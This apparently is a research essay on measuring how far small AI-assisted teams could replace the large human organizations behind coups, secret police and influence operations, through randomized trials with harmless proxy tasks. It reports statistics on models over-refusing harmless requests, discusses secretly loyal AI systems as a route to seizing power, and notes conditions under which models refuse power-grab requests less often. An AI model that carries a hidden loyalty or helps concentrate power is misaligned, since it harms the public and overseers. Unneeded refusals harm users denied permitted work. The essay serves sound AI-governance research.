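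Some duplication is deliberate, because rulers use it to protect themselves from their own armed forces. Political scientists call such steps coup-proofing. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) describes how rulers in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria put relatives and members of trusted communities in key posts, built armed forces parallel to the regular army, and ran several security agencies that watched the army and each other. Similarly, one of the Stasi's priorities was to monitor party officials, army officers and the police.

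In Singh's terms, members of a parallel force have different payoffs from other soldiers. If any new ruler would disband the presidential guard, its members lose from a successful coup even if they join it, so they have a reason to fight even when the coup looks likely to succeed. De Bruin (2020), in *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, finds that coup attempts fail more often where rulers keep parallel forces. However, creating a new one raises the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, because army officers resent the rival and may act before it grows.

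Duplicate agencies complicate any attempt to translate an AI team's output into a number of secret policemen. Suppose a ruler employs two agencies of 500 analysts each, and both write the same reports so that each can expose the other's lies. A small team with AI that produces one good set of reports has matched the work of 500 people, not 1,000. The ruler may still want a second set, because copies of one model could all share the same flaw or secret loyalty. A cautious ruler might therefore buy systems from competing developers and have them check each other. Forethought also recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers, but its aim is to make it harder for one person to seize power.

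### Participants, bystanders and workers

The number of people who take part in a coup is easy to confuse with the larger number it depends on. In Turkey in 2016, there were 8,651 active participants, but the plotters also needed most of the other 561,000 or so members of the armed forces to stay out of the way. Staying out of the way involves no work for AI to take over. AI could still affect whether these people resist, either by persuading them not to or by taking their place. Davidson suggests that a plotter would have enough support if a tenth of an army's AI systems were secretly loyal to them and the rest defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis.

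The third total is the number of people whose ordinary work keeps a country running. Before the Berlin Wall was built, between 11,000 and 23,000 East Germans were leaving through Berlin every month, many of them engineers, doctors, teachers and skilled workers. The government could not do without these people, though none of them worked for the secret police. Robert Gerald Livingston, a former American diplomat who also contributed to Spiekermann's volume, believes the economy would not have survived without the Wall. From 1961 on, 70 to 80 percent of the Stasi's arrest cases involved people who had tried to leave. AI that could do the work of engineers and doctors would weaken this dependence, but it would have to be much more capable than AI that reads mail.

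Military rulers can run into the same problem soon after an easy coup. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic one because so many parts of society had grown dissatisfied with it. To replace those people with AI, such a government would need systems that could run much of the economy, even though a few battalions may have been enough to bring it to power.

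Even a very large security service can depend on outside forces. The Soviet Union kept between 350,000 and 500,000 troops in East Germany, about four to five times the Stasi's final staff. Those troops helped crush the uprising of June 1953, when more than a million people joined strikes and protests. By 1989, Soviet leaders were no longer willing to use them. The Stasi reached its largest recorded size on October 31, 1989, and the Berlin Wall opened nine days later. Software that doubled the Stasi's output of reports would have given its leaders more information about the crowds, but not soldiers willing to stop them.

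## How would an experiment compare a small AI-assisted team with a large organization?

Researchers could measure how many people AI replaces by giving the same harmless job to groups that differ only in size and in whether they have AI. The job could be the relief-delivery task described earlier, with its shared trucks and unreliable depots. The numbers of plotters and secret police in past regimes don't allow this comparison, because nobody ran the same operation both with and without AI.

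### Four arms

The simplest complete design has four arms, because it combines two team sizes with two levels of AI access. The researchers assign people to the arms at random, give every group the same job and score all the results on one scale. Suppose the average scores out of 100 are these:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Team of 5 | 40 | 70 |
| Organization of 100 | 70 | 90 |

Without AI, a hundred people score 30 points higher than five. AI raises the small team's score by the same amount, so five people with AI match a hundred without it. But AI also raises the large organization's score to 90, so the five would still score well below a ministry that used the same system.

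The experiment needs small teams without AI. If it compared only small teams with AI and large organizations without it, perhaps to save money, team size and AI access would change together, and nobody could separate their effects. Suppose five people with AI and a hundred people without it both scored 70. AI might have made up for the 95 missing people, but five people might also have scored 70 without AI because the job never needed a hundred. AI could even have made the small teams slightly worse while the hundred people got in each other's way.

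*The Cybernetic Teammate*, the Procter & Gamble trial, used this four-arm layout with teams of two, the smallest possible. It had 154 individuals and 115 pairs working without AI, and 155 individuals and 126 pairs working with it. Compared with individuals without AI, pairs without AI produced work that was 0.24 standard deviations better (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average). The improvement was 0.37 for individuals with AI and 0.39 for pairs with AI. If the gains from AI and from a second person had added up, pairs with AI would have improved by about 0.6. AI and a colleague may have contributed much the same thing, although a gap of that size could also be due to chance.

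Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend another arm, in which the AI works alone. If it scores 70 with nobody directing it, the five operators are only passing on its output, and one operator might do as well as five. Their framework is meant for measuring how much AI increases people's ability to cause harm. Its main measure is the uplift ratio,

U = HAI / H,

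where HAI is the performance of people with AI and H is their performance without it. For the small teams in the table, U is 70/40, or 1.75. That is a ratio of scores and not of people, and here a modest-looking 1.75 goes with a twentyfold difference in headcount.

### What to fix in advance

The result will depend heavily on how much experience the operators have with AI. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), a retitled version of the interview study described earlier, one expert told Paskov and colleagues that complete novices may gain little from AI but might succeed after six months of learning to use it. A trial whose volunteers first see the system that day would therefore measure what AI does for beginners, and could underestimate what it does for people plotting to take over a country, who could practice for a year. To find the most a small team could do, the researchers should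 recruit experienced users or train people thoroughly.

Training can distort the comparison. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, warn that if only the AI group is trained, the training may also teach it about the task. In the Procter & Gamble experiment, everyone attended a refresher on the company's methods, but only the people with AI also had an hour's session on prompting for consumer-goods work and received a list of recommended prompts. Some of the measured effect of AI may therefore come from that session. Giving every group the same training would avoid the problem, even though half of the groups could not use what they learned about AI.

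The researchers also have to specify the exact model, any tools attached to it and the active safeguards, which can block even harmless requests, such as a planner asking how to get controlled painkillers through customs. They have to set the computing budget too, because five people running a thousand agents can work very differently from five people sharing one chat window. If each person in the AI arms gets $100 of computing, the organization has $10,000 and the small team has $500, so the organization may win because of its extra computing rather than its people. Giving each group the same total would isolate the effect of the people.

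A hundred strangers can't divide up the work in a job that lasts one afternoon, so the small team is likely to win whether or not it has AI. The protocol should also specify when teams may use the AI. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Too Late to Prune*, gave three-person teams the same language model for 15 minutes, either while they were collecting product ideas or while they were choosing among them. Experts rated the work of teams that had the model while choosing 0.62 standard deviations lower, although both groups used it about equally often.

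Finally, the researchers must decide whom the groups may hire or consult. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten people with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, whether or not they had AI. This help kept the volunteers going, but the completion rates no longer showed what either group could do without it. In a trial about headcount, the researchers should either forbid expert advice or count the hours as labor.

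### Why a hundred people count as one observation

Each organization counts as one observation because it produces one set of delivery plans and gets one score. Its members' results also aren't independent, since all hundred people may spend the week on the wrong plan if the head misunderstands the job. Sixteen organizations of 100 therefore give the researchers 16 observations, not 1,600. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which adapts standards from fields such as medicine and economics, also calls for randomizing whole groups when members influence each other. Counting this way, the Procter & Gamble trial got 550 observations from 791 people, and Huang and colleagues got 148 from 444.

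The cost rises quickly with the size of the organization. To detect a difference of d standard deviations between two arms, each arm needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

groups. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance, known as the power, of detecting a real difference of that size. For d = 1, n is about 16. With teams of 5 and organizations of 100, two arms need 80 + 1,600 = 1,680 people, and all four need 3,360.

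Small teams need fewer people, so it makes sense to use more of them. The precision of the comparison depends on 1/a + 1/b, where a is the number of small teams and b the number of organizations. If small teams have 5 people and organizations have 100, then 40 small teams and 10 organizations (1,200 people) give the same precision as 16 of each (1,680 people), since 1/40 + 1/10 = 1/16 + 1/16. The 40-to-10 split is close to the best mix, which has √(100/5), or about 4.5, small teams for every organization. The calculation assumes that scores vary equally in both arms, though, and a single organization that fails because of a bad manager would lower the average of ten more than the average of sixteen.

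Stricter standards raise these numbers greatly. The guidelines set the significance threshold for new claims about AI at 0.5 percent instead of 5, because early false positives could mislead a young field. They also suggest planning for effects of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when the likely effect size is unknown. Vaccaro and colleagues worry more about missing a dangerous effect, so they keep the 5 percent threshold and ask for 95 percent power.

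| Smallest difference to detect | Chance of a false alarm | Power | Groups per arm | People in two equal arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 5% | 80% | 16 | 1,680 |
| 1 standard deviation | 5% | 95% | 26 | 2,730 |
| 1 standard deviation | 0.5% | 80% | 27 | 2,835 |
| 0.4 standard deviations | 0.5% | 80% | 167 | 17,535 |

An experiment is unlikely to recruit 17,535 people. A trial with organizations of 100 can realistically detect only large differences. That may be acceptable, because a small team that replaces dozens of people should produce a large difference. The trial would be poor at answering finer questions, such as whether AI helps small teams more than it helps large organizations. According to the guidelines, testing for such an interaction takes about four times the sample needed to test the average effect of AI.

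Existing studies with teams are small by these standards. Of the past experiments on harmful tasks that Vaccaro and colleagues list, only one reports its sample in teams. It had 15 teams, with four to six per condition, so by the formula above it could reliably detect only differences of about 1.8 standard deviations or more. Huang and colleagues had about 30 teams per condition, enough to reliably detect a difference of roughly 0.7 standard deviations, but the effect they found was smaller, at 0.62. Small trials that find an effect tend to overestimate it, so the true effect of timing may be weaker.

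### When a small team does the same work

Suppose the small teams with AI average 68 points and the organizations without it average 70, with a standard deviation of 10 and 16 groups in each arm. The difference is far from statistically significant, but that doesn't show that five people with AI do the work of a hundred. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 9 points worse to 5 points better for the small teams, so they might be nearly a full standard deviation behind.

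A trial with three groups in each arm would usually find no significant difference even if the small teams were really a full standard deviation worse. In an ordinary uplift study, mistaking that result for evidence of no difference makes AI look harmless, because the researchers fail to detect what it adds. Here the same mistake makes a small team with AI look as capable as a large organization, so a very small experiment could cause unwarranted alarm.

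The researchers have to decide beforehand how much worse a team may be and still count as doing the same work, which is called the non-inferiority margin. With a margin of 5 points, the small teams pass only if the whole confidence interval for the difference in scores (teams minus organizations) lies above −5. If the teams and organizations are in fact equally good, a trial needs about 63 of each, or 6,615 people, for an 80 percent chance of the teams passing. Using 160 small teams and 40 organizations reduces this to 4,800 people. A margin of 10 points would need only 16 groups per arm, but then a team could pass while scoring lower than 84 percent of the organizations.

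The margin also has to be much smaller than what the extra people contribute. In the first table, organizations without AI beat small teams without AI by 30 points, so with a margin of 5, small teams with AI have to close most of that gap to pass. If the gap had been only 4 points, small teams without AI could have passed too, and passing would not have shown that AI helped. This is another reason to include small teams without AI.

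The claim that individuals with AI matched pairs without it at Procter & Gamble holds up fairly well by this standard. The individuals scored 0.13 standard deviations higher, and a rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.35. The lower end falls just within a margin of 0.1, though no margin was set in advance. Whether AI helps pairs is much less clear. Pairs with AI did not score significantly better than pairs without it, but the interval for the difference runs from about −0.1 to 0.4, so AI may have had no effect on them or helped them as much as it helped individuals.

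Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, which set both a lower and an upper limit on the difference in performance. A non-inferiority test, which sets only the lower limit, is enough to claim that five people with AI can replace a hundred, since a team that does better than the organization can also replace it. Researchers would need the upper limit too if they wanted to claim that the five are equivalent to a hundred people rather than two hundred.

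### Control groups, updates and shifting baselines

The hardest practical problem may be keeping AI out of the groups that are supposed to work without it. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that patients in the control group of a drug trial usually can't get the drug, but anyone can open a chatbot. The larger the group, the more likely it is that someone will. If each person has a 2 percent chance of secretly using AI, at least one person does so in about 10 percent of teams of five and 87 percent of organizations of a hundred. This secret use would make the organizations look better than they would without AI, so the trial would underestimate how many people AI can replace.

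The practitioners suggest restricted laptops, blocked websites and monitoring. They also suggest an amnesty at the end, so that participants can admit to using AI without penalty and the researchers can exclude their data. This works for individuals, but in an organization the cheater's colleagues have already built on the work, so the researchers would have to exclude all hundred people or none. Under the guidelines, the main analysis is by intention to treat, which keeps every group in the arm it was assigned to, and adjustments for cheating are a secondary check. Bonuses for good work also reward cheating, but without them the participants may not try very hard.

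Models can change during a study. One expert noticed that the same model had begun refusing more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available. If the researchers run all the small teams in March and all the organizations in June, an update in April could create or hide a difference between them. The best remedy is to use a fixed version that the developer promises to keep available. Running all the arms at the same time also helps, because an update then affects them equally, but the trial would still measure a changing system. Long trials are more likely to be affected by an update, but an organization may need weeks to work properly.

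Trials that compare each year's AI only with its predecessor can hide how much the gains add up. If each year's AI lets a team do 50 percent more than the year before, every trial would report the same moderate gain, while after three years teams would be doing 3.4 times as much. A trial arm without any AI provides a fixed reference point, but it becomes less realistic as fewer people work that way and as search engines and office software build AI in. A sensible design would keep that arm, add another with whatever tools organizations normally use at the time, and report both.

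Participants know whether they have AI, and those who do may work harder because they expect to succeed. Graders don't have to know who had AI. Under the guidelines, researchers remove identifying details, shuffle the submissions and check that graders agree with each other. They also choose one main outcome in advance, and the trial by Huang and colleagues shows how much that choice can affect the result. Teams that got AI late submitted 73 percent more proposals than teams without AI, but their ratings were not detectably better. Adding just 0.1 points per proposal would have put them ahead. A similar bonus for volume would favor AI-assisted teams in almost any office task.

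These recommendations mostly come from older fields, and nobody has yet tested whether following the 33 guidelines improves trials of AI. Reporting rules are even less developed. STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues' standard, lists 28 things a developer should disclose about chemical and biological tests of a model, including the exact version, the active safeguards and the human performance used for comparison. It was written for tests in which the model answers questions alone, and gives only preliminary advice on uplift studies, such as reporting how participants were recruited and how much AI experience they had. A report comparing small teams with large organizations would also need to include each group's size, the computing it used and any outside help it received.

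### Cheaper designs

Researchers could start with a small unaided team and enlarge it until it matches the team with AI, instead of running 10 or 16 organizations of a fixed size. They might try 10 people, then 20, 40 and 80, and stop at the first size that does as well. This takes far fewer people and gives a headcount directly, but the search can easily stop too soon. If the unaided team has a 20 percent chance of matching by luck at each of three sizes that are too small, the chance of stopping at one of them is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent. The researchers would need to test each size several times, which would use up much of the saving in people. Keeping the same people and adding newcomers would also distort the comparison, because the original members would have already practiced the job.

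Companies often introduce AI in one department or region at a time. The experts in Paskov and colleagues' study see this as a cheap way to compare employees who have AI with those still waiting for it, while both groups do their real work. But companies seldom also shrink departments at random, so the comparison shows what AI adds to an existing staff, not how small that staff could become.

The easiest option is to study a single case. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes an engineer at the Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco who used four AI agents to finish a software project in half the time planned for a team of four. That is an eighth of the planned labor. But no team of four did the project for comparison. If such a team would also have finished in half the planned time, the engineer used a quarter of the labor the team would have needed. The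 engineer was also experienced and knew the bank well, so others might not have managed it.

Romero-Severson and colleagues would abandon statistical significance because people differ too much and the trials are too small. They prefer to split a task into segments that everyone attempts, even after failing an earlier one, and to record in detail where people get stuck. For the relief job, this could show that small teams write good plans but fail to notice false reports from the depots. The method would be a good way to improve the task before a larger trial, but it could not establish how many people a team replaces.

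Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its scores on standard tests, and reserving human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift is alarming. Learning how scores relate to uplift requires a series of earlier trials, and none exists for whole organizations. For a first experiment, researchers could save more by running the cheapest arms first. Eighty teams of five, half of them with AI, need only 400 people. If AI makes no useful difference to those teams, researchers have little reason to recruit the 100-person organizations.

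## Which harmless tasks can stand in for illegitimate operations?

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to plan a coup or spy on dissidents, so they have to study a lawful job that needs the same kinds of work. Such a job is called a proxy task, and the relief deliveries in the earlier examples are one. A proxy task has construct validity if it measures what researchers want to know, which here is how much of an illegitimate operation's work a few people with AI could do.

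### Matching the mix of work

Researchers would first list the tasks that take up people's time in the real operation. They would then remove any that are harmful in themselves, such as deceiving or threatening people, and look for a lawful job that involves the remaining tasks in similar proportions.

Take an influence operation, an organized effort to shape public opinion that hides who is behind it. Much of its work would look familiar to anyone who has run an advertising campaign. Suppose its staff divide their hours as follows, and a lawful campaign divides them a little differently (all the figures are invented):

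| Work | Influence operation | Operation without the hiding | Lawful campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the audience | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| Writing, design and translation | 24% | 30% | 35% |
| Publishing and answering replies | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| Coordinating and approving | 16% | 20% | 15% |
| Checking facts | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Hiding who is behind it | 20% | – | – |

Adding up the smaller of the last two figures in each row gives an overlap of 85 percent.

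The proportions matter because AI saves much more time on some kinds of work than on others. Suppose it saves 90 percent of the hours spent on writing but only 20 percent of those spent on coordinating. A job that is 70 percent writing and 30 percent coordinating then needs 31 percent of its former hours (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8). If the proportions are reversed, it needs 59 percent.

Researchers could make AI look more useful than it is if they leave coordination out of the stand-in tasks because it is awkward to stage. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), AI agents that were good at the basic tasks were not always good at working together.

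The work that researchers leave out of the proxy also needs people. If hiding takes 20 percent of the influence operation's hours, and AI cuts the other 80 percent to a tenth but does none of the hiding, the operation still needs 8 + 20 = 28 percent of its original hours. The proxy alone would suggest 10 percent. A report on the experiment should therefore state what share of the work the proxy omits, even if it is often a guess. Records like those of the Stasi's Perleberg office, where 24 of 53 employees carried out surveillance, can improve the guess a little.

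### A public-information campaign

For the campaign, each group could have ten days to teach residents of a flood-prone county how to sign up for warnings and what to do when one arrives. Each group would be randomly assigned its own 500 residents, all volunteers who have agreed to receive the messages and answer questionnaires. The topic should be nonpartisan. A campaign about floods would also be easier to fund than one about voting, because Longview Philanthropy's call for proposals excluded partisan projects and projects aimed at influencing elections.

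Every group would start with the same fact sheets, survey of residents and messaging budget, and would have to work in three languages. On the sixth day, the county would correct an evacuation route, and the groups would have to find and replace everything that showed the old one. They would hand in their materials, a schedule, their replies to residents and a log of what they sent. A human organization would need opinion researchers, writers, designers, translators, fact-checkers, people to answer questions and managers to approve the messages.

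The main score could be the share of residents who afterwards know what to do, minus the share among volunteers who received nothing, with a penalty for each false statement. This measures what the campaign achieved, so sending leaflets that nobody reads would not raise the score. The score is also noisy. If 60 percent of residents would learn the right answer, the share measured in a sample of 500 has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, and in a sample of 100 about 5.

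Existing tests could supply individual tasks. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* describes how the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked AI models to write flyers and poems criticizing authorities. But one person can make a flyer in an afternoon, so it would have to be part of a larger campaign that needs an organization.

### Relief logistics

The relief task can stand in for moving and supplying the people behind a seizure of power, once weapons, force and hiding from the authorities are left out. The twenty towns from the earlier example already share trucks and have unreliable depots. Published relief models could make the rest of the task more realistic. In *An Adaptive Variable Neighborhood Search* (2026), helicopters fly from airports to several landing sites and back, and people travel to their assigned site to collect supplies, so a planner must choose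 which sites to open and how to reach them.

*CoRe-MARL* (2026) simulates relief centers where incoming supplies rise only after a delay and later taper off. Some centers are easier to cut off than others, but the planner isn't told which. Researchers could also make roads more expensive to use. *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization* (2026) converts a disruption of size W, between 0 and 1, into a cost increase of e^W − 1. If researchers treated that increase as a proportion of the normal cost, a fully disrupted road (W = 1) would cost about 2.7 times as much as usual. A storm can cause the disruption, so the basic task doesn't need an opponent.

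Each group would produce a daily delivery plan, the orders that carry it out and a record of its reasons for changing it. The human organization would have stock controllers, route planners, dispatchers, buyers, customs and medicine specialists, staff who phone the towns, and a duty manager. Researchers could score the result as

100 × (N − T) / (N − B),

where N is the number of person-days without clean water if nobody delivers anything, T is the number under the group's plan, and B is the number under the best plan that someone who knew every event in advance could have made. If N is 50,000, B is 10,000 and T is 18,000, the group scores 80.

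Business schools have used a simpler logistics test, the Beer Game, for decades. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much to order. Only the retailer sees customer demand, and the shared score is the total cost of storing stock and filling orders late. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents in all four roles with more than 100 students. The best setup cut average costs by up to 80 percent. It also passed data between the agents through a central coordinator, so a headcount experiment should give the human organization the same data.

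The Beer Game is far simpler than an organization, with four players who each choose one number a week, but it shows why an average score isn't enough. When Long and colleagues repeated identical games with earlier models that shared no information, total costs varied by 13 to 46 percent of the mean. Researchers should also report a system's worst runs, because plotters who get only one attempt would care much more about those than a relief agency, which might accept a system that is good on average.

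*SupChain-Bench* (Guan, Liu and Cao, 2026) provides longer office tasks, some taking more than 30 steps. The model investigates orders in a simulated company database. Grading is automatic because a script that follows the experts' procedure has already collected the right information. GPT-5 retrieved that information with 84.7 percent accuracy when it had the written procedure, but only 35.7 percent without it. Newer models may need less guidance, but a proxy that comes with a complete manual could still exaggerate how much AI would help an operation that has no manual.

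Other benchmarks could supply single steps of the relief job. *ORThought* (2025) introduces LogiOR, a benchmark of logistics and transport optimization problems. *DisasterBench* (2026) tests whether models can combine disaster-response tools that look alike but work differently.

### An analysis cell

An analysis cell, a small office that answers questions from documents, can stand in for the part of a secret police force that reads reports about opponents. The task involves no real people and no decisions about whom to arrest. Each group could receive an archive of 5,000 short reports, letters and price tables about a fictional country with a failing harvest. That is roughly as many documents as the Perleberg office's informers wrote in 1987. Some documents in the archive would contradict each other, and more would arrive every day.

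The groups would have a week to answer 60 questions, citing documents for each answer, and to write a two-page briefing. A human cell would include people who catalog documents, translators, regional specialists, a statistician, reviewers who challenge the conclusions and an editor. Software could grade the numerical answers, and experts who don't know which group wrote what could grade the briefings. For questions about what happens next in the story, each group would give a probability p and receive a penalty of (p − x)², where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty for an 80 percent forecast is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so overconfident groups would receive larger penalties.

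*AGORA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for the numerical part. It has 362 questions about eight archives, which together contain 9,664 real documents. Each question has one numerical answer, which the model has to work out from several files that may use different terms or units. In June 2026 the best of eight models got 59.4 percent right. But Guo and colleagues had removed every question that all three models on a screening panel answered correctly. This makes sense for comparing models, but it would make AI look less useful in a headcount experiment, because real offices also spend time on questions that AI can answer easily.

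If an archive covers a real historical event, a model may already know the answers. Guo and colleagues therefore discarded any question that one model could answer without seeing the documents. Researchers should repeat this check with whichever model the groups will use. An archive about a fictional country avoids most of this problem, but it requires writing 5,000 convincing documents.

For questions closer to intelligence work, researchers could draw on *GeopoliticalQA* (Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues, 2026), which has 5,525 questions generated from published reports on conflicts, sanctions and other political risks. About 69 percent of the questions are factual, and only 4 percent are about risks. The models tested had particular trouble with questions that were about risks or required inference, even when they had the right passages. A score on the whole set would therefore overstate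 how much AI would help a real cell that spent half its time on those kinds of questions.

*TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on scanned financial records, adds a list of known wrong answers to its answer key. A similar list would help researchers see why a group failed, for example because it had used last year's table.

### What refusals do to the result

A harmless proxy may overstate AI's help because models will do work for a flood campaign that they would refuse to do for a coup. PowerBench, the evaluation described earlier, gives a rough idea of the size of this error. Suppose AI can do 90 of every 100 hours of work in a proxy and people do the other 10. If the model refuses a share r of its work in the real operation and people have to do it instead, they work 10 + 90r hours.

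The models tested in PowerBench refused 23.6 percent of requests to take power from another party, which would raise the human work from 10 hours to about 31. They refused 41.3 percent when a whole society would lose power. That rate would raise the human work to about 47 hours, so the operation would need nearly five times as many people as estimated from the proxy. The most compliant model refused roughly 1 percent on average, which would raise the human work to only 11 hours. The calculation assumes that each request represents an equal amount of work, which PowerBench doesn't test.

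Other PowerBench results from Martorell and colleagues suggest that the measured refusal rates could be too low or too high. When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds of refusal roughly doubled, so operators whose agents pass work to other models might meet more refusals than a person typing the same request. But the tests were run with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off, and in a preliminary check on eight models, reasoning lowered refusals on average. In *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall also found that models resist authoritarian requests less when the purpose is less visible. Refusal rates also keep changing. According to Free Systems, the newsletter that published Hall's test, Anthropic has since used the test to train and evaluate Claude.

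A fictional setting can change how models respond. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared otherwise identical political requests and found that Chinese-developed models refused more often when the request concerned China than when it concerned another country or an invented one. These models might therefore give more help with an analysis exercise about an invented country than with the same exercise about China.

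Models also refuse some harmless tasks, so a proxy can understate how much AI helps. Martorell and colleagues included control requests that didn't shift anyone's power but might still trigger refusals, such as requests for dark fiction. Models refused 20.3 percent of these, almost the same rate as for the power grabs. The Oversight Board's *An Export We Don’t Want* reports that models refused 34 percent of requests for politically critical material about countries that punish such criticism, and 14 percent for countries that don't. Solopova and colleagues ran their own copy of an open model because commercial services often wrongly refused material about conflicts and humanitarian crises. A well-resourced operation could also run its own model, an option that volunteers using a commercial chatbot wouldn't have.

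Researchers should keep refused tasks in the analysis and count the hours people spend on them. If they dropped these tasks, the groups with AI would keep only the tasks their model accepted, while the groups without it would keep them all. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which repeated classic psychology experiments with AI agents as subjects, similarly found that selective refusals left different kinds of responses in the conditions it compared.

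Researchers running a headcount experiment could also report two results, one showing what the groups achieve with a model that accepts the whole task and the other with an ordinary commercial model. Testers of Claude Fable 5 faced a similar choice when its safeguards blocked some questions or handed them to an older model, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. Some tried to measure the new model alone, and others counted the refusals and handovers as part of its performance.

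### When the real operation is easier to automate

A lawful proxy may include work that the real operation would skip. In the table above, the campaign spends 10 percent of its hours checking facts, but an influence operation that doesn't care whether its claims are true spends none. If AI cut all the other work to a tenth and did none of the checking, the campaign would need 9 + 10 = 19 percent of its original hours. The operation would need only 10 percent of its own, not counting the work of hiding itself. Researchers relying on the proxy would then overestimate the people needed for this part of the operation by almost a factor of two. They could record checking hours separately and report the result with and without them.

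The format of the information also matters. An analysis cell working from scanned letters may spend much of its time correcting misread words, whereas a modern surveillance office would receive many of its messages as searchable text. Relief planners may have to phone depots because the stock records aren't online, but an army that tracks its vehicles electronically could give an AI system that data directly. Researchers could run part of the proxy with paper records and part with clean digital ones to see how much the format affects the results.

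### Checking a proxy before relying on it

Before the trial, researchers could ask people who have run campaigns, supply operations or analysis offices how much of each kind of work different jobs require. These raters would see general descriptions of the jobs, without knowing which one was the proposed proxy. Each job would need several raters. Three analysts who rated Solopova and colleagues' questions on a three-point scale all gave the same rating 63 percent of the time, but their average agreement beyond chance was only 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the ratings were at the top of the scale, which lowers that figure. If raters of proxy tasks agreed no better, averaging ten raters' scores would raise the reliability to about 0.76.

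Vaccaro and colleagues suggest describing each task with 18 numbers that cover the thinking, knowledge and resources it requires and the risks it poses, then using those numbers to calculate how similar two tasks are. In their example, a harmless biology task and a dangerous one differ by 0.4 to 0.6 on the four risk numbers but by at most 0.2 on each of the other 14. Evaluators who are measuring labor should give the risk numbers little weight, because a harmless proxy has to differ on them.

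Vaccaro and colleagues' formula gives this pair a similarity of 0.78 and an 88 percent chance that the proxy is valid. With the same settings, two tasks with a similarity of zero would still get a 68 percent chance. They chose the settings only for illustration, and researchers would have to replace them with values estimated from real results.

Researchers can also run all three proxies and compare the results. If three operators with AI match about 30 people on the campaign, the relief job and the analysis, similar results on other office work become more plausible. If they match 10, 40 and 200 people, an average would be misleading, and researchers should report each result separately. Close agreement could still come from a shared flaw. For instance, all three proxies are harmless, so comparing them cannot show how much AI refusals would matter in a real operation.

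The most demanding check is to predict the result of a task that nobody used when designing the proxies. Vaccaro and colleagues' procedure compares AI's effect on the proxy with its effect on the harmful task, but researchers often can't measure the second effect. They could instead use another lawful job, such as rescheduling a hospital's appointments after a fire, and write down their predictions for several combinations of model and team before anyone attempted the job.

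The required accuracy of the predictions is unsettled. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest in their main text that a proxy should explain more than 25 percent of the variation in results on similar tasks, but in their appendix they accept a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6 percent. Small samples make either standard hard to apply. If 10 combinations of model and team produce a correlation of 0.5, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.9. With 30 combinations, it runs from about 0.2 to 0.7.

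## What should the large organization in the comparison be?

The baseline organization is the large human organization whose performance the small team has to match. The result depends on which organization is chosen and on whose work counts as part of it. Suppose three operators with AI score 80 on the relief task. A hundred strangers hired for the study might also score 80, and so might sixty relief agency employees who have worked together for years. The operators would then match a hundred people in one comparison and sixty in the other.

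### Five possible baselines

Researchers can assemble an organization, use an existing one, look one up in old records, ask experts how large one would have to be, or simulate one.

| Baseline | What researchers observe | Cost | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembled for the study | The whole job, under the small team's conditions | Very high | Overstates what AI replaces, because strangers lack routines |
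| Existing organization | The whole job, done by practiced staff | High | Overstates it if everyone on the payroll counts |
| Records of past work | Results under other conditions | Low | Usually overstates it, because older staffs had older tools |
| Expert estimates | Nobody working | Very low | Depends on the experts, but sellers of AI will overstate it |
| Simulation | The consequences of assumptions | Low | Understates it if the simulated staff work too smoothly |

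Strangers need time to find out who is good at what. Researchers could give them a practice week and a second trial job, and check whether their scores are still rising. At $40 an hour, a practice week and a working week for 100 people would cost $320,000, so ten such organizations would cost $3.2 million, not counting rent or software.

An existing organization has established routines, but some of its staff have other duties. If 60 of a relief agency's 400 employees do the job, comparing the operators with all 400 would make AI look almost seven times as useful as comparing them with the 60. Counting only the 60 can understate AI's usefulness, because they rely on contacts, forms and databases that colleagues built up over years. Many agencies also now use AI every day, and if researchers take it away for the trial, they disrupt the routines that made the agency worth studying.

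Records take little effort to collect, but even official ones have gaps. Moseley (2003), in *Operation Iraqi Freedom*, the air commander's statistical summary of that year's war in Iraq, acknowledges that some figures are only the "best" available. Expert estimates take even less effort. For example, the Itaú engineer described earlier beat a plan for four people that was an estimate. Researchers could ask several managers for separate estimates before anyone knows the small team's score, and test the managers' accuracy on a job whose real staffing is on record.

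A simulation can cover organizations too large for anyone to hire, but small omissions can distort its results. If a file must cross ten desks and each has a 5 percent chance of sending it back to the first, the average file needs about 13.4 desk visits. A model that leaves out these returns counts only ten, which underestimates the work by about a quarter. Using AI agents to play the staff also means that the baseline is no longer an organization without AI.

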